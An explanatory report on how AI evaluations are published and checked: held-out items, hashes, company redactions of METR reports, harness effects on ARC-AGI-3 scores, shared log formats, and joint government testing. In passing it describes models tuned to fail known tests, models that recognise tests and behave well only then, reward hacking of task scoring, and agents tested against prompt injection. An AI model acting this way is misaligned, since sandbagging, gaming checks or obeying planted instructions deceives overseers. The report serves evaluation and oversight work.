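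The Forum's rule makes sense for details about a particular pathogen, since nobody can take them back after publication. It makes much less sense for the number of test items or the graders' qualifications, because withholding those makes a report harder to check and publishing them seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

Contamination is a reason to hide the items, the answers and any transcripts that quote them, but not the procedure or the scores for numbered items. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single sample question carries far less risk than publishing the whole test. Once evaluators have retired a test, contamination can no longer spoil it, and they can release any items that aren't dangerous in themselves.

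Evaluators sometimes put a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters, in published test data. A developer can then filter files containing it out of training data, and an evaluator can check whether a model has learned it. But this fails if someone copies the questions to another website without the string, and the Canadian institute warns that it is generally hard to keep anything public out of training data.

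A developer can also deliberately tune a model to a published test by generating thousands of similar questions and training on them, even after removing the originals from the training data. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than their general ability warrants.

In tests for dangerous abilities, however, a developer usually wants a low score. Ordinary contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. It would be much worse if a developer tuned the model to refuse or fail the known questions, because the model would then look safer than it is.

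Tuning, unlike contamination, can be a reason to hide part of the procedure. If a developer knows an automatic grader's exact instructions, it can train a model to write answers that the grader will score highly. Publishing a scenario may also make models more likely to recognise it as a test. Evaluators therefore have good reason to withhold grader instructions and scenario scripts while they are still using them.

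Evaluators have no good reason to hide a test's general design. A developer who knows that a cyber test involves retrieving a hidden string from a practice network can train the model to break into networks, but the model would then have the dangerous ability the test is meant to detect. Tests of how a model is inclined to behave are more fragile, because a model can recognise the scenario and behave well only in that case. Evaluators can still publish the script for such a test once a new one has replaced it.

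### Keeping some questions back

Evaluators can publish part of a test and keep the rest private. Anyone can then inspect the published items, and the evaluator can use the private ones to check whether models have been exposed to the public ones or trained for them.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 public items right and 70 of 100 comparable private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 5.5 percentage points. The 20-point gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 4,000 tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 31 points.

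This calculation doesn't show what caused the gap. The model may have seen the public items by accident, the developer may have trained it on similar ones, or the private items may be harder. The evaluator can make a difference in difficulty unlikely by writing all 200 items first and choosing at random which to publish. The evaluator can also test a model trained before the public items came out. If that model scores about the same on both sets, the private items probably aren't harder. Whatever the cause, 70 per cent is the safer estimate of how the model being evaluated would do on new questions of the same kind.

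The evaluator should also check whether a model does worse on public questions than on comparable private ones. A model that scored 40 per cent on public questions about a dangerous subject and 65 per cent on the private ones may have learned to fail the public ones.

A small private set works much less well. If the model had got 14 of 20 private items right, its score would still be 70 per cent, but the gap would be only about 1.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen. The Canadian institute says evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, but only withholding a large proportion substantially reduces the risk of contamination.

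Someone also has to keep the private items safe, and the Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties are well suited to the job. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The tests run in a closed environment, but the programme has started with image analysis in fields such as quantum science rather than dangerous abilities (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

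### Fingerprints, samples and a second reader

Before testing a model, an evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of a document that contains the test items, the scoring rules and the score that would count as alarming. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and secure enclaves use such hashes to identify software. Publishing the hash does not reveal the document, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash. If the evaluator later drops the hardest questions or moves the threshold, the revised document will not match the published hash, and anyone with permission to see the document can detect the change.

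Short files need extra protection, because an outsider can guess their contents and check each guess against the hash. Ten multiple-choice questions with four options each have only about a million possible sets of answers (4¹⁰), which an ordinary computer can try very quickly. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash prevents this.

A hash doesn't show whether the questions are any good. Sample questions help with that, and STREAM allows evaluators to redact them. Its own sample question, from an imaginary bioweapons test, leaves out the pathogen's name and the trait to be modified, but keeps enough for readers to see that the task is complex and requires a detailed plan, not just a fact. It also gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile.

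An evaluator could still choose an unusually impressive sample. To prevent this, it could publish a separate hash for each item and let someone else draw the sample at random. If 20 of 100 items were faulty, a random draw of five would include at least one of them about 68 per cent of the time. For dangerous subjects, the drawn items would have to go to a trusted reviewer instead of the public.

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for withholding sensitive details if the developer says in its report that it shared them with an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, and the reviewer provides a statement about them. Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for elicitation, with the reviewer publicly confirming that the developer followed good practice.

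The value of this depends on what the reviewer writes. Readers learn only that a document exists if the reviewer writes "We have received the full procedure." They would learn much more from a statement that three virologists examined all the items, found errors in four, reran the test without those and got a score two points lower. The reviewer also needs to be free to publish an unfavourable statement, which a developer with the power to demand cuts could prevent.

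A second reader can come from outside AI. A toxicologist may be better able than a machine learning researcher to judge whether a chemistry question tests a real obstacle to making a weapon. A statistician could check the scores without seeing the chemistry. Splitting the review this way would give each person only the secrets they need, and each could sign for the part they had checked.

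## Redaction and the right to publish

An evaluator who has worked inside a company knows proprietary information, such as how much computing power the company uses for each stage of training or how well an unreleased model does on tests. The company will usually want some control over what the evaluator publishes, and how much control it gets can vary considerably even between the same two organisations. Of four pieces METR published about Anthropic between 1 September and 5 November 2026, Anthropic had the right to edit one, veto another and redact the other two.

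### What a company can do to a draft

Suppose an evaluator stages 40 simulated attacks inside a company to test the software that monitors its AI agents. The monitor misses 12, and nine of those went through an internal tool that it doesn't cover. The evaluator's draft gives these figures and concludes that the monitoring is inadequate. (The example is invented.)

| Control | What the company can do | What could happen to the draft |
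|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Refuse to let the report appear | Nobody reads it, or the evaluator softens "inadequate" to "could be improved" to get permission |
| **Redaction** | Remove facts but not conclusions | "Inadequate" stays and the figures go, so readers can't judge whether the word is fair |
| **Correction** | Point out errors, which the evaluator decides whether to fix | The company shows that four of the missed attacks fell in a scheduled outage, and the miss rate drops from 12 in 40 (30 per cent) to 8 in 36 (22 per cent) |
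| **Advance notice** | Read the report early, with no power to change it | The company extends the monitor to the missing tool and announces the repair on the day of publication |

A company can benefit from a right of approval without ever using it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, there would probably have been no disclosure. Even a long series of published reviews that disclose no interference therefore wouldn't show that a company never blocks one.

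The right to edit a report is a weaker form of the right to approve it. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. METR could presumably have refused to sign off, but readers still can't tell which organization wrote each sentence.

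Companies can also redact selectively. If the company in the example removed the figures 40 and 12 but left in the 28 attacks that its monitor caught, every remaining sentence would be true, but the word "inadequate" would look unfair.

A company's right to correct errors in a draft report usually makes the report more accurate, but the company has little reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. If a draft contains five errors that make the company look worse and five that make it look better, and the company points out only the first five, the errors left in the published version will all favour it.

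A company can also revise its report after an evaluator criticises it, which can make the criticism look unfounded to anyone who later reads both. METR dealt with this well in May. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though it agreed with that conclusion on other grounds. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anthropic planned changes, so METR wrote an updated review, but it also published the original and recommended that people read that version.

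### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a joint public report.

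No company had the right to approve that joint report. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not as a request for permission. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and they could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of their information.

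If a company leaves a joint evaluation and readers aren't told, the report can be biased even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose ten companies join a pilot, two of them have a serious problem, and one of those two leaves. Readers who don't know how many companies started will see a problem at one company out of nine, or 11 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty with unpublished trials, and they reduce it by registering trials before the results are in. An evaluator could announce at the start how many companies had joined, without naming them, so that readers could tell from the final count whether any had left.

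METR also said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the pilot. This need was part of the reason METR offered the silent exit. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

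A good editor would often cut a weak and marginal claim too. But METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and nobody can check that without seeing what it left out. Avoiding comparisons also keeps customers and regulators from learning which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. They would want to know, and that company might fix its monitoring sooner if they knew.

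The companies had no right of approval, so none of this came from one. Even without a company veto, an evaluator may still consider how what it publishes will affect its chances of another contract.

METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Some interesting details that supported its key claims were removed without a note, so a reader could wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. METR stands by the report's conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public should see.

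### What Anthropic cut

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

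METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore check some parts of METR's argument much better than others.

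| Question | What METR could publish | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **How fast are Anthropic's models improving?** | Scores on a composite of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions | The judgement that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, which also rests on evidence Anthropic cut |
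| **How much of the speed-up is due to AI?** | A subjective estimate of about 80 per cent | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
| **Could it speed up further?** | The finding that no bottleneck METR saw would prevent it | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

The composite is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Most of the METR team accepted the estimate of about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

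Anthropic's reason for the cuts makes them hard to interpret. Evidence that research is speeding up often shows *how* it is speeding up, which is what a rival would most like to know. A company that removes whatever might help rivals will therefore tend to remove the best evidence for acceleration, even if it has no wish to mislead anyone, and the published case will look weaker than the full one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying just that. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

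That may be right, but readers can't confirm it. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different view from the same documents.

This difficulty has already arisen with the 80 per cent estimate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers get faster, it has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that the extra computing deserves part of the credit for faster progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by about 46 per cent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), while doubling both would speed it up by 100 per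 cent. On this reasoning, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't answer an argument about compute for experiments. Tadepalli doesn't have the real figures and has to infer from Anthropic's incentives how much the company increased its compute for experiments. Anthropic lists information about compute as commercially sensitive, so the argument may stay unresolved for some time.

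Evidence can also be missing because the evaluator never gathered it, and a right to publish is of little use in that case. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR could report that this had happened. It also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access.

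### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

METR read the private version of the same report for the companion review it published alongside its November assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have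 been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it was much more definite than what the company had written privately. A fair summary would have been "probably a little under two, possibly over", and that wording seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

The difference matters because a doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold compares progress with the past, while the risk report compared research with and without AI's help, so the two factors could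 differ. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. So even a heavily redacted report gave someone outside the assessment enough information to disagree with the company on a specific point. Anthropic also deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish a comparison that made Anthropic's own report look worse, even though its terms let it redact any non-public information.

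### Evidence that rivals could use

Cotra had made the case for publishing evidence in a September essay, before the redactions became an issue. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If scientists can read the evidence, they can form their own views instead.

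Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn about their competitors' safety practices in enough detail to try them, which is hard to do in private because sharing details with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could join the argument about standards, and they could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving fast. People could also evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

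Cotra doesn't expect complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra worked on, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the November cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could show other developers how to go faster.

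Cotra and Anthropic both think companies could learn from one another's reports, which Cotra wants and Anthropic fears. Whether this is good depends on what the companies learn. Everyone is safer when rivals copy an inexpensive way to catch agents that misbehave. But if they copy a way to run experiments in half the time, the whole industry moves faster, so someone who worries about losing control of AI has a good reason to want that method kept secret.

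The developers' argument is therefore strongest for evidence about how research is speeding up, the subject of METR's assessment, and weakest for evidence about safeguards and monitoring. It still has some force for a safeguard or monitoring weakness that attackers could exploit, but only until the company fixes it. Even with acceleration, a rival learns much less from the size of the speedup than from the methods behind it. If a competitor read an estimate that Anthropic's training methods are improving three times as fast as before, it would learn that something is working, which it probably suspects already, but not what.

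The same redaction can slow a dangerous race and protect a company's lead in it, and outsiders can't tell which purpose the company had in mind. Anthropic probably had both. This is a reason to give someone outside the company a say in what to redact.

### Limits, labels and an arbiter

The open letter on embedded evaluators would allow redaction only for a limited time and in certain categories. One of those is intellectual property, which is broad enough to cover practically everything METR's table lists as missing. In October, Anthropic gave narrower examples for its newer terms: customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture. An estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't obviously fit any of these, so METR's next report on the subject should show whether the new terms make a difference. A clearer rule would define the harm instead of the type of information, and permit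 a redaction only if the passage would help a competent rival or attacker do something they couldn't already do.

How long a redaction should last depends on what it protects. A forecast of how an unreleased model will score loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale, and a description of a security hole stops being dangerous once the company fixes it, but a training method may stay valuable for years. It is therefore often best for a redaction to end when a particular event happens, such as the model's release, with a fixed date as a backstop. A fixed delay of a year would be too long for evidence about acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, a year's delay would cover as much progress as two years did before. The evidence would still be useful then, because readers could check whether METR had judged it well.

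A label shows readers whether a redaction affects a conclusion. METR's labels have become more informative since the pilot, and its November assessment described every redaction important to its conclusions, in the table or the text. But the evaluator decides what is important, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Labels can also be left out when other people repeat a finding. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives METR's estimate as "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, with no range and no mention of redactions.

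Evaluators could make labels more useful by giving two answers to each main question, one based only on the published evidence and the other on everything they saw. Readers of the November assessment can partly work this out for themselves. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9, and METR's overall judgement is about 2, so the hidden evidence apparently didn't move the central estimate much. For AI's share of the acceleration there is only the figure of 80 per cent. If METR had added that it would have guessed 60 per cent from the published evidence alone, readers would know how much they were taking on trust. (The 60 is invented.)

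An outside arbiter could settle disputes over redactions, which Anthropic's current terms leave to the company. The arbiter would read the disputed passage in private and decide whether it fell within the agreed categories, much as American judges can privately inspect records that the government has withheld from freedom of information requests. The arbiter would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a real trade secret, and a deadline of a week or two so that a dispute couldn't delay publication indefinitely. A company might object to letting one more person see its secrets.

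The arbiter wouldn't have to review every cut. If a company had made 40 cuts and ten were unjustified, an arbiter who checked ten at random would find at least one unjustified cut about 96 per cent of the time. A company that knew this would probably be more careful about the 30 cuts that weren't checked, too.

### Who gets the fuller version

Some readers can see more than the public without much risk. A company's own directors are the easiest case, because the company can hardly claim that showing them its trade secrets would help a competitor. Directors should therefore always get the evaluator's full text, though this helps the public only if the directors act on it.

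Another option is to give vetted reviewers material that the public doesn't see, as Anthropic has done with METR for several of its reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. For a review in March, METR (2026) received a version of a later sabotage report with five passages that the public version omitted. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also shared some results of its internal monitoring for the February risk report, along with its staff survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. Those details probably helped METR notice the miscounted response, which a reader of the public report alone would have had little chance of finding.

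In the November assessment, though, METR was the vetted reviewer and wrote the report itself, so checking its judgement would take a second vetted reviewer. The business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in late November. On 4 December Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined because the information was so sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

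The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to White the same day. He granted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

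Byrne's argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts concerned companies that train models, which a parliamentary committee doesn't do, but every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. If each reader had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak would be about 5 per cent with five readers and about 26 per cent with thirty. Even a specialist organisation can make mistakes, as METR (2026) showed by disclosing two security near misses from that spring.

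Instead of providing a copy, Anthropic could, for example, let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a supervised room, without phones, and take away only notes that both sides had checked. Most politicians would need the adviser because the evidence is ambiguous even to the researchers who produced it. If Anthropic refused this too, the risk of a leak would be a much less convincing explanation.

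Confidential readers help the public only if they can say something specific afterwards. An adviser might say, for example, that they had examined METR's unpublished reasons for the 80 per cent figure and thought those reasons supported anything from 50 to 90 per cent. Anthropic could approve such a statement without revealing any training methods, and Tadepalli would at least learn whether the argument about computing was still open.

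## Making results from different evaluators fit together

When a company has redacted the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, a second evaluator's result may be the best check outsiders can get. That check works only if the results are interoperable, meaning that each evaluator can understand and use what the other has produced. Results can fail to fit together at four levels. (The failures in the table are invented.)

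| Level | What has to match | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Software and file formats** | One evaluator can open the other's files and run its tasks | The log opens only in software that the first evaluator wrote for itself |
| **Test procedure** | Each knows the harness, budget, number of tries and scoring rule the other used | Both run the same 50 tasks, but one allows ten tries at each |
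| **Meaning and thresholds** | A score measures the same thing for both, and they agree on which scores are dangerous | Both report 60 per cent, which one calls alarming and the other calls low |
| **Recognition** | An authority will act on another's findings without redoing the work | A British institute finds a serious flaw, and a regulator abroad starts again from scratch |

Replication, which means repeating a test to see whether the result holds, requires a matching procedure. But evaluators can also use each other's results without replicating them, for instance to decide what to test next.

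Uniform testing, in which everyone runs the same tests, doesn't guarantee interoperability. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the use of different harnesses, the software that runs the test.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it in November 2026, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this score only in a special setup. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quoted the same month.

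ARC Prize had explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested the previous model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which summarises older material instead of cutting it off.

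| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness changes both the headline score and the apparent effect of effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum more than triples the score on the standard harness but hardly changes it with the adapter. The best run on the standard harness also cost more, about $26,000 compared with $19,000.

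Trends are just as easy to misread. ARC Prize lists 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September. The July score comes from the standard harness and the September score from the adapter, so the 92-point rise in eight weeks partly reflects the change in setup. On the standard harness alone, the gain was about 55 points.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9 per cent score. The headline is only half right, because every score, including the 62.7 per cent, depends on a harness as well as the model.

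OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of retained reasoning and compaction on GPT-5.6. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI had a point, since a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move penalises a model built to rely on it. But if every company used its own harness, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better software. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately and labels them, because the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. Someone assessing what a capable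 criminal could do with a model needs the adapter result.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) makes a similar argument about dangerous capabilities. It reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, when the harness used compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model. The token budget can matter as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on one of its own cyber ranges from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising.

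The playbook's main advice is to choose the harness to suit the claim:

- To find out what a system can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
- To find out which of two systems is better, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- To find out whether safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could manage, including any custom harness. UK testers did this with GPT-5.5, building a harness that reused one successful jailbreak across many malicious requests.

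Reports should describe the harness and the budget, including tokens, retries, time and cost. If performance was still improving at the highest budget, the report should call the score a lower bound. OpenAI also recommends giving the expected cost per success where that applies. For example, a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of tries looks weak, but at $50 a try an attacker would pay only about $1,000 per success.

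This is good advice, and evaluators who followed it would give readers the information they need to reconcile most conflicting scores. OpenAI's choice of a shared harness is more debatable. It asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests using the open-source version to compare coding agents from different companies. Codex makes sense as a baseline for OpenAI's models because customers use them that way, but using it to compare OpenAI with its rivals could introduce the same fault that OpenAI found in ARC Prize's harness, in OpenAI's favour.

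### From a task to a shared record

Evaluators are more likely to report their settings if their software records them automatically. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, does this. The institute's *Inspect* describes over 200 ready-made evaluations and a common structure for writing new ones. Each evaluation has a dataset of problems with target answers, a "solver" that gets answers from the model, and a scorer that grades them.

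This report began with 50 practice-network tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string. An evaluator who ran them in Inspect would share the result with another evaluator as follows.

1. The evaluator writes the task. The dataset holds the 50 challenges and their strings, the solver is an agent with a command line and one attempt at each challenge, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the string.
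2. Inspect runs the model in an isolated container and writes a log. The log holds the model's name, the settings, the software versions and the tokens used, along with the messages, tool calls and score for each challenge. The model solves 30 of the 50.
3. A reviewer reads the log and finds that the dataset had the wrong string for one challenge, so a correct answer counted as a failure. The reviewer corrects the score and Inspect recalculates the total as 31 of 50, or 62 per cent. As UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* explains, the log keeps the original score along with the reviewer's name and reason.
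4. A second organisation opens the log in its own software. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* lists commands that export a log as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and print a description of its fields. Transluce has built a converter that loads Inspect logs into Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts.
5. A different converter turns the log into an Every Eval Ever record, which someone can compare with results from software other than Inspect.

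Every Eval Ever consists of a schema (a fixed list of fields and rules for filling them in) and a public database of results. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats.

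The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* includes a record from Arcadia Impact, which ran xAI's Grok-2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The record marks Arcadia Impact as a third party, names version 0.3.87 of Inspect and gives an accuracy of 0.03846, which is 1/26. That score could come from one right answer in 26, with a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, or from ten in 260, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Readers therefore also need the number of questions to judge the score's precision, but averaged across the 31 formats, only 30 per cent of results include it.

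For 98 per cent of the results in the database, the service or software that ran the model is unknown. Most of the results come from research papers, and a common format can't recover settings that nobody recorded. Model names also cause problems. Batzner and colleagues' table of the most tested models lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. If these are the same model, its 1,214 results should put it in second place, just ahead of GPT-4.

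### What the format can't carry

The database's automatic checks can confirm that a record has the required fields, but not that the score is right or that the test was any good.

A shared format is better at exposing disagreements between results than at explaining them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, as saying that "once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light". Batzner and colleagues tried this by rerunning 14 tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on three models and comparing the answers with the official ones question by question. They couldn't compare any answers on one test because the same recipe had selected different questions, which they traced to a change in row order in the data-processing software. On another test, the official answers from a model called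 Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. When details of how the model ran are missing, the format can reveal such a difference without identifying its cause.

Tests of dangerous capabilities fit the format least well. An evaluator can't publish the file of questions and answers from a bioweapons test, so outsiders would get only the summary. An evaluator who tested a version of a model without safeguards would probably have to explain that in a free-form field, which other software may ignore. The format also only partly supports tests of several interacting models.

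Finally, two records can have the same label and mean different things. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some software averages the error over tokens and some over words. On the same text, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the total error is the same. The choice also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word, because the two models split words into tokens differently.

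Such differences matter most near a risk threshold. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a given chance of completing. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at 10 hours (an invented threshold), two evaluators using the same tasks and transcripts could disagree about whether the promise applied because they scored those successes differently.

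### When government institutes tested together

The international network of government testing institutes has run three joint exercises to develop common methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on one model in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, described this trial as a proof of concept. The next exercise covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

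The third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results but identifies the models only by letters. This suits an exercise about methods, but it prevents other evaluators from comparing their results with the network's.

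One part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but either had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website or were easy to carry out unsafely. People and two other models graded the results.

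Model A behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14 to 35 per cent. With 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between Model A's best and worst languages. But the gap doesn't establish that the model is less safe in some languages than in others, because several other things varied too.

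- **Translation.** Some translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the task relied on, and the tool then failed.
- **Graders.** Different institutes graded different languages. Some people forced a pass or fail where others marked a case as impossible to assess, and they disagreed about borderline tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.
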